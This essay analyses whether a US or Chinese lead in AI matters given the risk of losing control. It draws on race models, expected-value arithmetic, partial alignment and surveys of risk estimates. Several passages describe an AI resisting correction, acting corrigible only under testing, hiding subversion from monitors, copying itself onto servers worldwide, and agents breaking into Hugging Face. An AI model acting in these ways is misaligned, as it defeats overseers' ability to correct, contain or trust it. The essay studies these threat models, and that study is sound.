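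People who can stop an AI system may not know when to stop it. When Patel asked what would make someone at DeepSeek shut a system down, Shih gave the example of an AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Party bans, faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned superintelligence would have strong reason to avoid anything so obvious. If it wrote essays loyal to the Party and ran factories well, the people watching for subversion might see nothing wrong.

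Even if they saw a problem, they might keep quiet. The June 2026 writer, reminded of Chernobyl, thought officials under pressure to win the AI race might ignore a problem or fix it superficially, since nobody wants to be known as a troublemaker. A worried employee in China would have to tell the Party privately, and the warning would help only if someone there was willing to listen and able to understand it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a related "authoritarian data problem" in AI censorship, in which a state that represses speech more tightly has less relevant data to work with. Engineers who have learned to keep bad news to themselves could similarly leave the Party short of information about AI.

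Patel objected that the Party had so far reacted enthusiastically to better AI. After DeepSeek's success, large companies hurried to adopt its models, and Xi Jinping met its founder and called for faster progress in technology. Shih agreed that the Party wanted to develop AI and would spend heavily on it, and he thought Xi personally wanted to win the competition with the United States. A reader of the June 2026 post added that the Party might come to see AI as an excellent way to enforce loyalty. A government that depended on AI to stay in power would find it much harder to switch the AI off.

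Much then depends on Xi. Shih said that no one in the Party's policy groups would dare to argue with him, and that officials who drag their feet risk a purge. Work on a system could stop quickly if Xi became convinced it was dangerous, but if he thought the danger was exaggerated, perhaps nobody could overrule him. Patel noted that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a leader who is not up to the job. Shih thought Xi was probably better prepared than current American leaders, because experts in China brief the top leadership all the time.

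If the argument is right, Chinese authorities would stop or delay a valuable AI system because it resisted correction or hid what it was doing, even if its output was politically harmless and stopping it helped the United States. The American government would act later on similar evidence, and mostly after a leak or a public outcry. Taking a chatbot offline for what it said about Xi would be evidence only of censorship.

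Censorship might make Chinese AI harder to control. Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a system that learns to give false accounts of politically sensitive events might become better at deceiving people generally. If so, Chinese models should be better at deception than American models of the same overall ability. The June 2026 writer looked for studies showing this and found none. The writer also pointed out that American developers train their models to handle some subjects in approved ways.

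### Central control

A government that can order a halt can also order its companies to stop competing with each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that competing projects each have a reason to develop new capabilities first. A single project in their place would have no domestic rival and might spend longer on safety.

Delaney thinks that if China took the lead, the state would probably have brought its AI developers under central control by then. He counts this in China's favour, but considers the benefit fairly weak and says that centralisation creates problems of its own. One likely problem is that a single set of managers would decide whether a system is safe, with no domestic competitor that has an interest in exposing their mistakes. The project would also still have a foreign rival, and it might move faster if it pooled the chips and staff of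 several companies.

Central control is not unique to China either. Forethought discusses it as an option for the West, and in Patel's interview with Shih, Chinese AI still involved several companies. Patel asked how the government would send every Huawei chip to DeepSeek, and Shih thought that might justify a new high-level group for AGI. Such an order would be a sign that centralisation had begun. Its effect on safety would depend on what the central project did next. If the argument is right, the project should spend longer testing each model before using it than the separate companies did.

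### Why equal odds need an argument

The claim that the leader makes no difference to the odds of losing control needs its own support, just as the claim that America is safer does. Having arguments on both sides is not enough, because they may not cancel out. If the leader does make a difference, that alone does not show which country is safer.

Someone could argue that the odds are the same whichever country leads because alignment is so difficult that nobody's efforts would help, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about methods like today's. Someone could instead argue that alignment is so easy that nobody needs to try very hard. A less extreme possibility is that American and Chinese developers read the same research and copy each other's methods until they are equally good at alignment. The countries would still differ in how soon the authorities hear of a problem and what they do about it,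 since those depend on governments as well as engineers. These differences might happen to balance, as they nearly do in the first two rows of the table, but a new whistleblower law or a change of leader in either country could upset the balance.

In the April 2025 discussion, Porter came close to arguing for equal odds. He wrote that a superintelligence would be so powerful that the differences between human political systems would be tiny by comparison, and that neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers was written with such a being in mind. He found it hard to predict from a country's political system what its superintelligence would be like. But until a superintelligence was built, governments and companies would still be deciding how to train it and whether to stop. Porter also thought that accidents of culture and individual psychology might matter more than the political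 system. Those could also differ between the two countries, though nobody can say in advance which country would benefit.

Not knowing which country is safer is also different from knowing that they are equally safe. Suppose one country has a 30 percent chance of losing control and the other a 50 percent chance, but nobody knows which is which. For a decision made today, this is the same as if both risks were 40 percent. But if someone could find out which country was safer and help it to lead, the risk would fall to 30 percent, which would not be possible if both risks were 40 percent.

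## The case that the leader matters when alignment is partial

Even if the United States and China ran the same risk of losing control of AI, it could still matter which of them led. People might lose control of only some of what AI does, and the leader would then decide how to use the control that remained. The irrelevance argument assumes that control is all or nothing, so it becomes weaker the more likely partial control is.

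Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, treat alignment as a matter of degree, since an AI's goals can match its controller's more or less closely. They call an AI statically aligned if its goals match the controller's now, and dynamically aligned if they still match when the controller's goals change. For example, an AI that is only statically aligned might learn to enforce a country's laws and keep enforcing them after parliament repeals them.

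### What the controller would still decide

The controller would have the most influence over an AI that obeyed orders but had no values of its own. The controller would decide whom the AI helped, whom it harmed and who else could give it instructions. Rendall and colleagues expect political leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and an AI without values would have no reason to object. It would still not be fully aligned, because it would ignore anything the controller forgot to mention. If a minister told it to lower food prices, for example, it might do so by stopping exports to a country that then went hungry.

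An AI might instead absorb some of its builders' values and miss others. For example, it might learn to keep people healthy and safe but not to let them make their own decisions. If nobody could give it orders, the government of the day would have little influence over it, but the people who chose its training data and which answers to reward would already have influenced it a great deal. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks this could happen because developers try to teach an AI both to have good values and to accept limits on its power, and they could partly succeed with the values but fail with the limits.

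People might also keep control for a few years and then lose it. During those years the leader could decide who owned the data centres, what rights citizens had and which jobs AI took over. It could also train AI systems to enforce these rules later. Participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* disagreed about what the two governments would do in that time. One expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally. Another replied that Xi Jinping has spoken against "welfarism", and that American voters would get a few chances to change course before anything became permanent.

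Rules made in this period might not last. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025, David Duvenaud argued that people could lose control gradually even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Once AI could do everything more cheaply than people, citizens would cost their government money and contribute nothing to the economy. They could only campaign for a larger share of what AI produced, and governments that restricted civil liberties might have an advantage over those that did not. A leader that wanted its rules to last would have to protect them from this pressure as well as from misaligned AI.

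Some powerful systems might stay under control while others did not. For example, a misaligned AI might copy itself onto servers around the world while the leader's other systems still followed orders. The leader would then have to decide whether to bargain with the escaped AI, whom its own systems should protect, whether to lend them to other countries and how much freedom to give them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems that do not prioritize power are likely to lose influence to systems that do, and that an aligned AI may not stay aligned while it competes with powerful misaligned ones. The leader could therefore lose to the escaped AI if it restricted its own systems too much, or lose control of them if it restricted them too little.

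Of these outcomes, the leader would matter least in the one where an uncontrolled AI left people a share of the world's resources. If the AI gave everybody the same amount, it would make no difference who had built it. The leader would matter only if the AI had learned from its builders that people should have a share, if it favoured its builders' country, or if it kept a bargain it had made while its builders could still switch it off.

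### Whether nearly right is good enough

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morality reliably and in detail. If he is right, many of these outcomes would be nearly worthless.

Yudkowsky gave examples of what could go wrong if an AI had learned almost everything people care about but missed one thing. An AI that had not learned about boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that had learned which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, would feel as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. An AI that put no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he was not sure that such a mind is possible. None of these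 systems would correct itself, because by its own standards it would not have made a mistake.

Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one of the omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would be. He also wrote that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay illustrates his view more than it proves it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support a similar worry more briefly, arguing that people need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals an AI could have would be bad for them. But developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and the worry is weaker if training usually gets close to what they intended.

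If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that had learned nearly all of its builders' values would produce a future about equally empty whether the builders were American or Chinese. The irrelevance argument would therefore hold for an AI that nobody can correct, but perhaps not for one that a government still controlled, because the government could notice that something was missing and tell the AI to restore it.

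The post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once they are fully spelled out. Suppose U measures how good the world is by human standards, and W, which is always between 0 and 1, measures something else the AI wants. An AI that maximises U + W will never give up more than one unit of U, because it can gain at most one unit of W in return. If the best possible world scores 1,000 on U, the AI will produce one that scores at least 999.

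This argument works only if the unwanted goal has a limit, because an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would give up everything else for them. It also concerns goals added to human values, whereas Yudkowsky's examples concern values left out. A reader of the post replied that the world can contain plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximise, such as carbon dioxide. The reader also thought that people value some things, perhaps including autonomy, only as a means to other things, and that leaving these out of an AI's final goals would therefore do no harm. That may be true of some values, but it would be risky to rely on friendship arising as a by-product.

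Fragility can also make the leader matter more, because people's values differ. If small differences in values lead to completely different futures once a superintelligence acts on them, an American and a Chinese leader with obedient AI might each create a future that the other thought nearly worthless. Anyone who uses fragility to dismiss partial alignment has to accept this or explain why the differences between people are less dangerous than those between people and a partially aligned AI.

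Researchers also disagree about whether an AI that cared only slightly about people would spare them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted the Sun's energy could leave the Earth alone and still have almost all of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, thinks an AI might well care enough to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, because the AI might have many other slight concerns and might satisfy its concern for people in a way that no living person would want. It might also kill people early on to stop them from building a rival AI. This dispute matters little to the question of which country leads unless one country's training is more likely to produce that slight concern.

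### Whether partial control would last

Partial control might not last long enough to matter. People who discovered that their AI was only partly aligned would try to correct it, and a capable AI might try to stop them. That conflict would leave them with either full control or none. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that static alignment in particular may quickly turn into misalignment, since the controller's goals can change while the AI's stay the same.

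Christiano has argued that a system that is corrigible enough, meaning that it accepts human correction readily enough, tends to become more corrigible, because it would help people find its faults, including any remaining resistance to correction. If he is right, developers who got fairly close to full control would end up reaching it.

Nobody knows how corrigible a system needs to be, and one that only acted corrigible during tests would not improve in this way. Davidson mentions an argument associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that corrigibility is "unnatural", which could make it harder to teach than good values. Present safety training is also easy to undo. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which a tiny amount of further training overwrote the safety training, which they think may be only a "shallow behavioral gloss". That research shows that present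 methods do not give a model any strong tendency to stay as its developers made it, but people changed the models on purpose, so it does not show that a model would drift if left alone.

If Christiano is right, partial control would become full control, and the leader would matter more. If partial control collapsed instead, the leader would matter only for what it did before the collapse. A government with six months might disarm its rivals or publish everything it knew about alignment, but one with six hours could probably do neither.

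### Whether builders leave an imprint

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 language models, including six American and four Chinese ones, for signs of their builders' values. A journal published the study in January 2026.

The researchers chose 3,991 politically important people who all had entries in the Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish editions of Wikipedia. They asked each model to describe these people in whichever of those languages it supported, without saying they were interested in its opinion. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This method was meant to resemble ordinary use more closely than a political questionnaire does, since a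 model's answers to direct questions can change with the wording. The researchers also tagged the people using 61 kinds of label, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, to see which causes each model favoured.

Models from different regions gave different assessments, and so did the same model in different languages. An axis that the researchers describe as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Another axis, from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power, accounted for 11.3 percent. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

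That comparison changes the language as well as the developer, so it exaggerates the developer's influence. Buyl and colleagues also averaged each region's models over all the languages the models answered in, and the regions' models still differed. They concluded that developers' choices probably matter, as well as the text available in each language. But some models support fewer languages, so even these averages may partly reflect language. The researchers did not try to identify the causes of the differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models.

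Which company leads may matter as well as which country, because models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's was relatively favourable to people who supported the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to people who supported China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for Chinese users while Alibaba wants to beat Western models on international rankings.

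*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that American values persist in Chinese models. It cites two earlier studies that compared GPT models with tens of thousands of people from dozens of countries, and found that the models answered questions about values more like people in the West than people elsewhere. But those models were American. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared two American models with two Chinese ones and found the American models individualist and the Chinese models collectivist. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* points out that their only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom they treated as a stand-in for people in the West.

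Both findings could be right. A Chinese model might answer general moral questions much as an American model does, perhaps because both were trained on much of the same text, and still describe a Hong Kong politician differently. Chinese developers can train on much of the American writing about rights and progress that one participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expected to shape American models by default. The two countries' models are therefore more likely to differ because of what developers do after that training.

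The evidence is better for an imprint on what models write than on what they would do with power. A model can describe a politician favourably without a goal of helping him govern, and Tegmark's objection that training may change only what a model says applies here too. The 19 models were also chatbots from 2024, and any imprint on them might not persist in a superintelligence.

### Whether a human takeover could be worse

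Davidson leans towards thinking that AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to do the same, though he is not very confident in his argument and calls it a rough research note. Most of the debate, by contrast, treats total loss of control as the worst thing that could happen.

He starts by observing that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than most people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still sometimes profit from them, but developers can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward it only for behaving well.

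But an AI or a person that had seized power would not be typical. The AI's training would have failed, and its values might be terrible, since nobody knows much about what future AI will value. Davidson thinks the training would mostly have failed to instill restraint, so the AI might still want good things but refuse to let anyone stop it. A person who seized power over the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He admits that a ruler whose power was secure would have less reason to mistreat people. He also expects that an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

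The weakest step is the inference from today's AI to future AI. Developers are running out of internet text, and future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources. Davidson accepts that AI trained this way might waste much of the future on things of no value to people, but he expects it to have learned enough kindness to also do a lot of good. If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, this is far too hopeful. The note also dates from January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After that incident, a chatbot's calm manner looks like weaker evidence of how AI agents behave when pursuing a reward.

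A cruel dictatorship with obedient AI might be worse than an AI takeover. If so, whether making AI easier to control is an improvement depends on who gets control, and the leader's identity matters more than it would if every human-controlled future were better than losing control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment can increase the danger of misuse. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that does not reliably follow instructions, and alignment techniques remove that obstacle. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback from an AI instead of from people, and its developers acknowledged that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

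An AI aligned with everybody's interests would ignore nobody's, so the danger of misuse does not follow from the meaning of alignment alone. In practice, though, whoever holds a model can usually retrain it. Companies now train their models to refuse some requests even from their own designers, and a superhuman AI that tried to resist misuse would probably succeed. But a government could force the designers to remove the refusals, and corrigibility would make this easier, because a fully corrigible AI would accept correction from whoever was in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that partial alignment could combine misuse and takeover, since an AI might follow instructions well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still be misaligned enough to take over later.

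They also think society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Laws and institutions can do little once someone releases an AI that is able and determined to overpower humanity. Whether anyone misuses an obedient AI depends on who has access to it, what they want and who is watching them. So as alignment improves, more of the remaining danger comes from whoever controls the AI, which might not be the national government. Company managers or a few officials could take control of an obedient AI in either country, and Katzke and Futerman warned of such a coup in the United States.

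## How likely misalignment must be before the leader stops mattering

Anyone who says that misalignment makes the leader unimportant should be able to say how high the risk has to be. Part of the answer is arithmetic. Let A and B be two possible leaders, neither of which stands for a particular country, and treat all their values as illustrative. Call the chance of losing control p and the value of the future if people keep control v. If losing control counts as 0, then:

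value of a lead = (1 − p) × v

Here p is the chance that people lose control once the leader has built AI powerful enough to decide the outcome.

Suppose a future in which humans keep control of AI is worth 1 if A leads and 0.6 if B leads, a future in which they lose control is worth 0, and the risk of losing control is the same under both. At a risk of 10 percent, the expected value is 0.90 if A leads and 0.54 if B leads, a difference of 0.36. At 50 percent the difference is 0.20, and at 95 percent it is 0.02. The difference shrinks as the risk rises, but reaches zero only when loss of control is certain.

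Someone might reasonably stop caring before that. A person who ignored differences smaller than 0.05 would stop caring who led once the risk reached 87.5 percent, and one who ignored differences smaller than 0.01 would stop at 97.5 percent. The formula doesn't determine which differences are too small to matter, and even 0.01, a hundredth of the value of humanity's whole future, may be a great deal.

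### Two reasons to prefer a leader

If the risk also differs between A and B, the difference between the two leads splits exactly into two parts:

difference = (average chance of keeping control × difference in v) + (average v × difference in the chance of keeping control)

Multiplying this out cancels the mixed terms (A's chance times B's value, and B's chance times A's value) and leaves the value of A leading minus the value of B leading. The first part corresponds to the reply that the controller's values matter whenever people keep control, and the second to the reply that the leader changes the odds of keeping control.

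For example, suppose the risk of misalignment is 40 percent if A leads and 50 percent if B leads. A's lead is then worth 0.60 and B's is worth 0.30. Of the 0.30 difference, 0.22 comes from the leaders' values (the average 55 percent chance of avoiding misalignment, times the 0.4 gap in how good an aligned outcome would be) and 0.08 comes from the odds (the 10-point difference in risk, times the average aligned outcome's worth of 0.8).

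As the average risk of misalignment rises, the difference between the two countries' risks matters more relative to the difference in their values. If the average risk is 95 percent, a gap of 2.5 percentage points between their risks matters as much as the whole difference in their values. If the average risk is 10 percent, the gap can't exceed 20 points, because neither risk can be below zero, and even a 20-point gap would matter less than half as much as the difference in values. So people who expect disaster have more reason to ask which country is safer than which has the better values.

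The two parts can also offset each other. If A has a 50 percent chance of keeping control and B has about 83 percent, B's greater safety makes up for its worse future, and both leads are worth 0.50. Apart from a coincidence like that, claim (a), that the leader makes no difference at all, is true only if both leaders are certain to lose control or have the same p and the same v.

Claim (b), that the leader matters less than the misalignment risk, is much easier to satisfy. If the risk p is the same whoever leads, it reduces the value of A's lead by p, while the choice of leader is worth 0.4 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 29 percent, and (b) is true above that. The threshold would be 9 percent if B's future were worth 0.9, and 47 percent if it were worth 0.1.

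The participant in the October 2025 discussion who attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to takeover risk was estimating how the difference divides between these two parts. If the futures were worth 1 and 0.6 and the average risk were 50 percent, that division would require a risk of about 42 percent under A and 58 percent under B. If B's future were worth 0.9, it would require only about 48 and 52 percent. The estimate is therefore little guide to how far apart the two countries are, and a person could accept it while thinking that both parts are small.

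This division also seems hard to make consistently. Another participant gave somewhat more weight to the safety benefits of a large American lead than to the winner's values, but would not have been surprised to reverse the order within six months. A third had heard the same person name takeover risk as the main worry about China on one occasion and Chinese values on another.

### The remaining 5 percent

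In a separate forum exchange, one person argued that the United States had no reason to work on a technology that would end humanity just because China was working on it. Another person replied that this followed only if the disaster was certain. When the first person said a 95 percent risk was surely enough, the reply was that in the remaining 5 percent of cases it matters a lot which country is first, because that country would probably dominate the world.

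This is a correct reply to claim (a). At a 95 percent risk, A's lead is worth 0.05 and B's is worth 0.03, so A's is two-thirds more valuable, as it would be at a 10 percent risk. But it is a poor argument for building the technology. Even if A were certain to lead, the result would be worth only 0.05. A 6 percent chance of an agreement that removed the danger and secured a future worth 1 would be better, even if failing to reach the agreement meant losing everything. The first person made a similar point, that a government could try to stop other countries from building a doomsday weapon without building one itself.

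### Adding partial control

So far people either keep control or lose it. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance of total loss, a 30 percent chance of partial control and a 20 percent chance of full control. Let partial control be worth half as much as full control, so 0.5 under A and 0.3 under B. Then:

- A's lead is worth 0.35 (30 percent of 0.5 plus 20 percent of 1).
- B's lead is worth 0.21 (30 percent of 0.3 plus 20 percent of 0.6).

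The difference is 0.14. If partial outcomes were as worthless as total loss, it would be 0.08. So two people who agree that the chance of less than full control is 80 percent can disagree considerably about how much the leader matters.

The extra 0.06 depends on how much of the leader's influence survives, not on how good a partial outcome would be. If an AI gave people a future worth 0.5 no matter who had built it, a lead by either country would be worth more, but the difference between the two would fall back to 0.08.

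Partial outcomes matter most for people who are nearly certain that alignment will fail. Someone who gives full control a 5 percent chance might split the remaining 95 percent into 70 percent for total loss and 25 percent for partial control. The difference between a US lead and a Chinese lead is then 0.07, more than three times as large as when the whole 95 percent counted as total loss.

### When racing pays

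Claim (c) is that the leader's identity gives no good reason to race. To test it, suppose racing would raise A's chance of leading from 60 to 80 percent. Suppose also that the risk of losing control is the same whoever leads, but that racing may increase it, for instance because developers skip safety work.

If people keep control, the future is worth 0.84 on average without the race (60 percent of 1 plus 40 percent of 0.6) and 0.92 with it. At a 50 percent risk of losing control, not racing is worth half of 0.84, or 0.42. Racing is at least as good only if the chance of keeping control is at least 0.42 ÷ 0.92, or 45.7 percent, which means the race can raise the risk to no more than about 54.3 percent. For a starting risk of 10 percent, the same calculation puts the limit at about 17.8 percent.

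The table repeats the calculation with A and B swapped, so that the country with the worse future is the one that races, and then with one future worth less than zero.

| A's future | B's future | Average value if people keep control, without and with the race | Highest risk at which racing pays, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 and 0.92 | 17.8% | 54.3% |
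| 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 and 0.68 | Never pays | 44.1% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.40 and 0.70 | 48.6% | 71.4% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.10 and −0.20 | Never pays | Never pays |

After the swap, A's race is worth it only if it makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the race would have to lower it to about 44 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent, even eliminating it would not be quite enough.

In practice, each government is likely to think the future would be better if it led. If each values its own lead at 1 and the other's at 0.6, each could decide to race based on the first row. If both race and their efforts cancel out, A's chance of leading stays at 60 percent while the risk rises from 50 to 54 percent. The expected value of the future, as A judges it, then falls from 0.42 to about 0.39. Racing can therefore benefit one country if the other's behaviour stays the same, but leave both worse off if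 both race.

One forum writer did a fuller calculation of this kind, drawing values at random from ranges instead of fixing them. The writer assumed an average risk of 10 percent if the United States won a race, 20 percent if China won it, and 15 percent if China built the technology without a race. On a scale where an international project that kept control would be worth 1, these three futures were worth 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85, also assuming control was kept. Racing scored slightly higher than not racing, at 0.75 against 0.72. Campaigning for an international project was better than racing if the chance of success was 20 percent, but not if it was 10 percent.

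A critic pointed out that the model made China certain to lead if the United States did not race, although China might slow down too. The writer then explained that the model's risk figures were meant to suit a typical reader. The writer's own estimates of the risk were about 60 percent overall, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45 percent without one. Those estimates reverse the model's result, because at a risk of 60 percent a race would be worth at most 0.38 even if the United States were certain to win, while a Chinese lead without a race would be worth about 0.47.

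### When losing control is not the worst outcome

The last two rows of the table apply if a cruel dictatorship with obedient AI would be worse than losing control, which Davidson considers possible. If B's future is worth −0.5 and the risks are equal, the difference in value between A leading and B leading is 0.75 at 50 percent risk and still 0.075 at 95 percent.

If B's future is worse than losing everything, B's lead becomes less bad as B becomes more likely to lose control. Its value is −0.45 at a risk of 10 percent and −0.025 at 95 percent. Someone who ranks the outcomes this way should also accept a race that raises the risk from 10 percent to as much as 48 percent in return for a 20-point increase in the chance that A leads. Anyone who finds that reckless has reason to reconsider the ranking.

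Control by either country could also be worse than losing control of AI. One participant in the October discussion thought the fear of being enslaved by a Chinese government with superintelligence was legitimate, but didn't expect an American government's rule to "look pretty either". If both would be worse, making AI more obedient would not help, and the only good result would be for neither country to build it.

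### Where estimates of the risk stand

Estimates of the risk cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives results from a December 2024 survey of researchers. The median was 10 percent, a quarter of the answers were 1 percent or lower, and a quarter were 25 percent or higher. The two medians come from different surveys, so they are weak evidence that researchers became more worried in between.

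Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long dismissed such fears, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Christiano at 46 percent and Yudkowsky above 95 percent. The list is second-hand and mixes several definitions of doom. It also includes a figure for Yudkowsky even though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he refuses to give one.

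Some people have recently given high figures for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

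The table below treats some of these figures as if they were p, with futures worth 1 and 0.6 and equal risks.

| Risk | Who gives a figure like this | Difference between the leads | Value the risk takes off A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median researcher, 2023 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 10% | Median researcher, 2024 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 25% | Upper quarter of researchers begins here, 2024 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
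| 46% | Christiano | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 95% | Yudkowsky, at least | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 99.9% | Yampolskiy | 0.0004 | 0.999 |

Given these values, the typical researcher should think the leader matters more than the misalignment risk, and Christiano should think the reverse. The leader is close to irrelevant only in the last two rows.

None of these figures is exactly p, however. Most allow for the possibility that nobody builds such powerful AI, so p would be higher. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10 percent and sees a 50 percent chance that anyone builds such AI would have a p of 20 percent, if all the danger comes from that AI. But many of the figures also include disasters that people cause by misusing AI, and leaving those out would make p lower.

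Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The second figure is closer to p because it assumes AI that can at least match the best people, but it excludes any loss of control that kills few people. At a 2026 gathering on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That question covered every cause, and most people who attend such a gathering have already decided that the danger is serious. One attendee did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on it, so that person would classify as partial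 control some outcomes that others call loss of control.

Language models' estimates vary far less than researchers' do. Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 question and got a median of 10 percent, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including earlier surveys, so the similarity of their answers is no reason to be more confident in the 10 percent figure.

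People who work in national security have answered a question close to claim (c). Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 American officials, officers and experts with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. The think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Respondents also said how much risk of this they would accept before they stopped favouring a push for American leadership. The think tank's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. Ten million deaths is far short of losing everything. Respondents also ranked deliberate misuse as the greatest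 AI threat to the United States, so their limits were not only about loss of control.

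## Whether racing for the lead raises the risk

Racing to put a preferred country ahead is worthwhile only if it doesn't add too much to the risk of losing control. The break-even calculation gave the largest acceptable increase in that risk, but didn't estimate how much a race would add. Nobody has raced to build superintelligence before, so researchers have mostly used game theory to study the question, working out what each side would do if it responded as well as it could to the other. In most of their models, the danger grows with how much the racers care about who wins.

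### Why a close rival makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model that many later ones build on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

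Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives the example of a team with an enmity of 0.4, which considers a rival's win 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The laggard can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level that is lower than the leader's by more than the capability gap. It has two options:

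- Let the leader win, which is worth (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety.
- Cut its own safety just enough to win, which is worth the leader's safety − the gap.

The laggard prefers to cut its safety if enmity × the leader's safety is greater than the gap. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its own safety low enough that the laggard doesn't find this worthwhile. The result is:

leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

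The table shows the risk of disaster that this formula gives.

| Capability gap | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A gap of 0.25 means that the leader could take a quarter of full precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. Nobody knows how many months of lead that would be in a real race. The formula also depends on the leader being as careful as it can be without losing, which a real leader might not be.

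Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more. For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and chance gives each a capability between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But if enmity is low and taking risks matters more than capability, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

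More competitors also make the race more dangerous if everyone's capability is public. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent rises to 67 percent. This matters for the United States and China because each has several companies trying to build advanced AI.

### When believing that the leader matters adds to the danger

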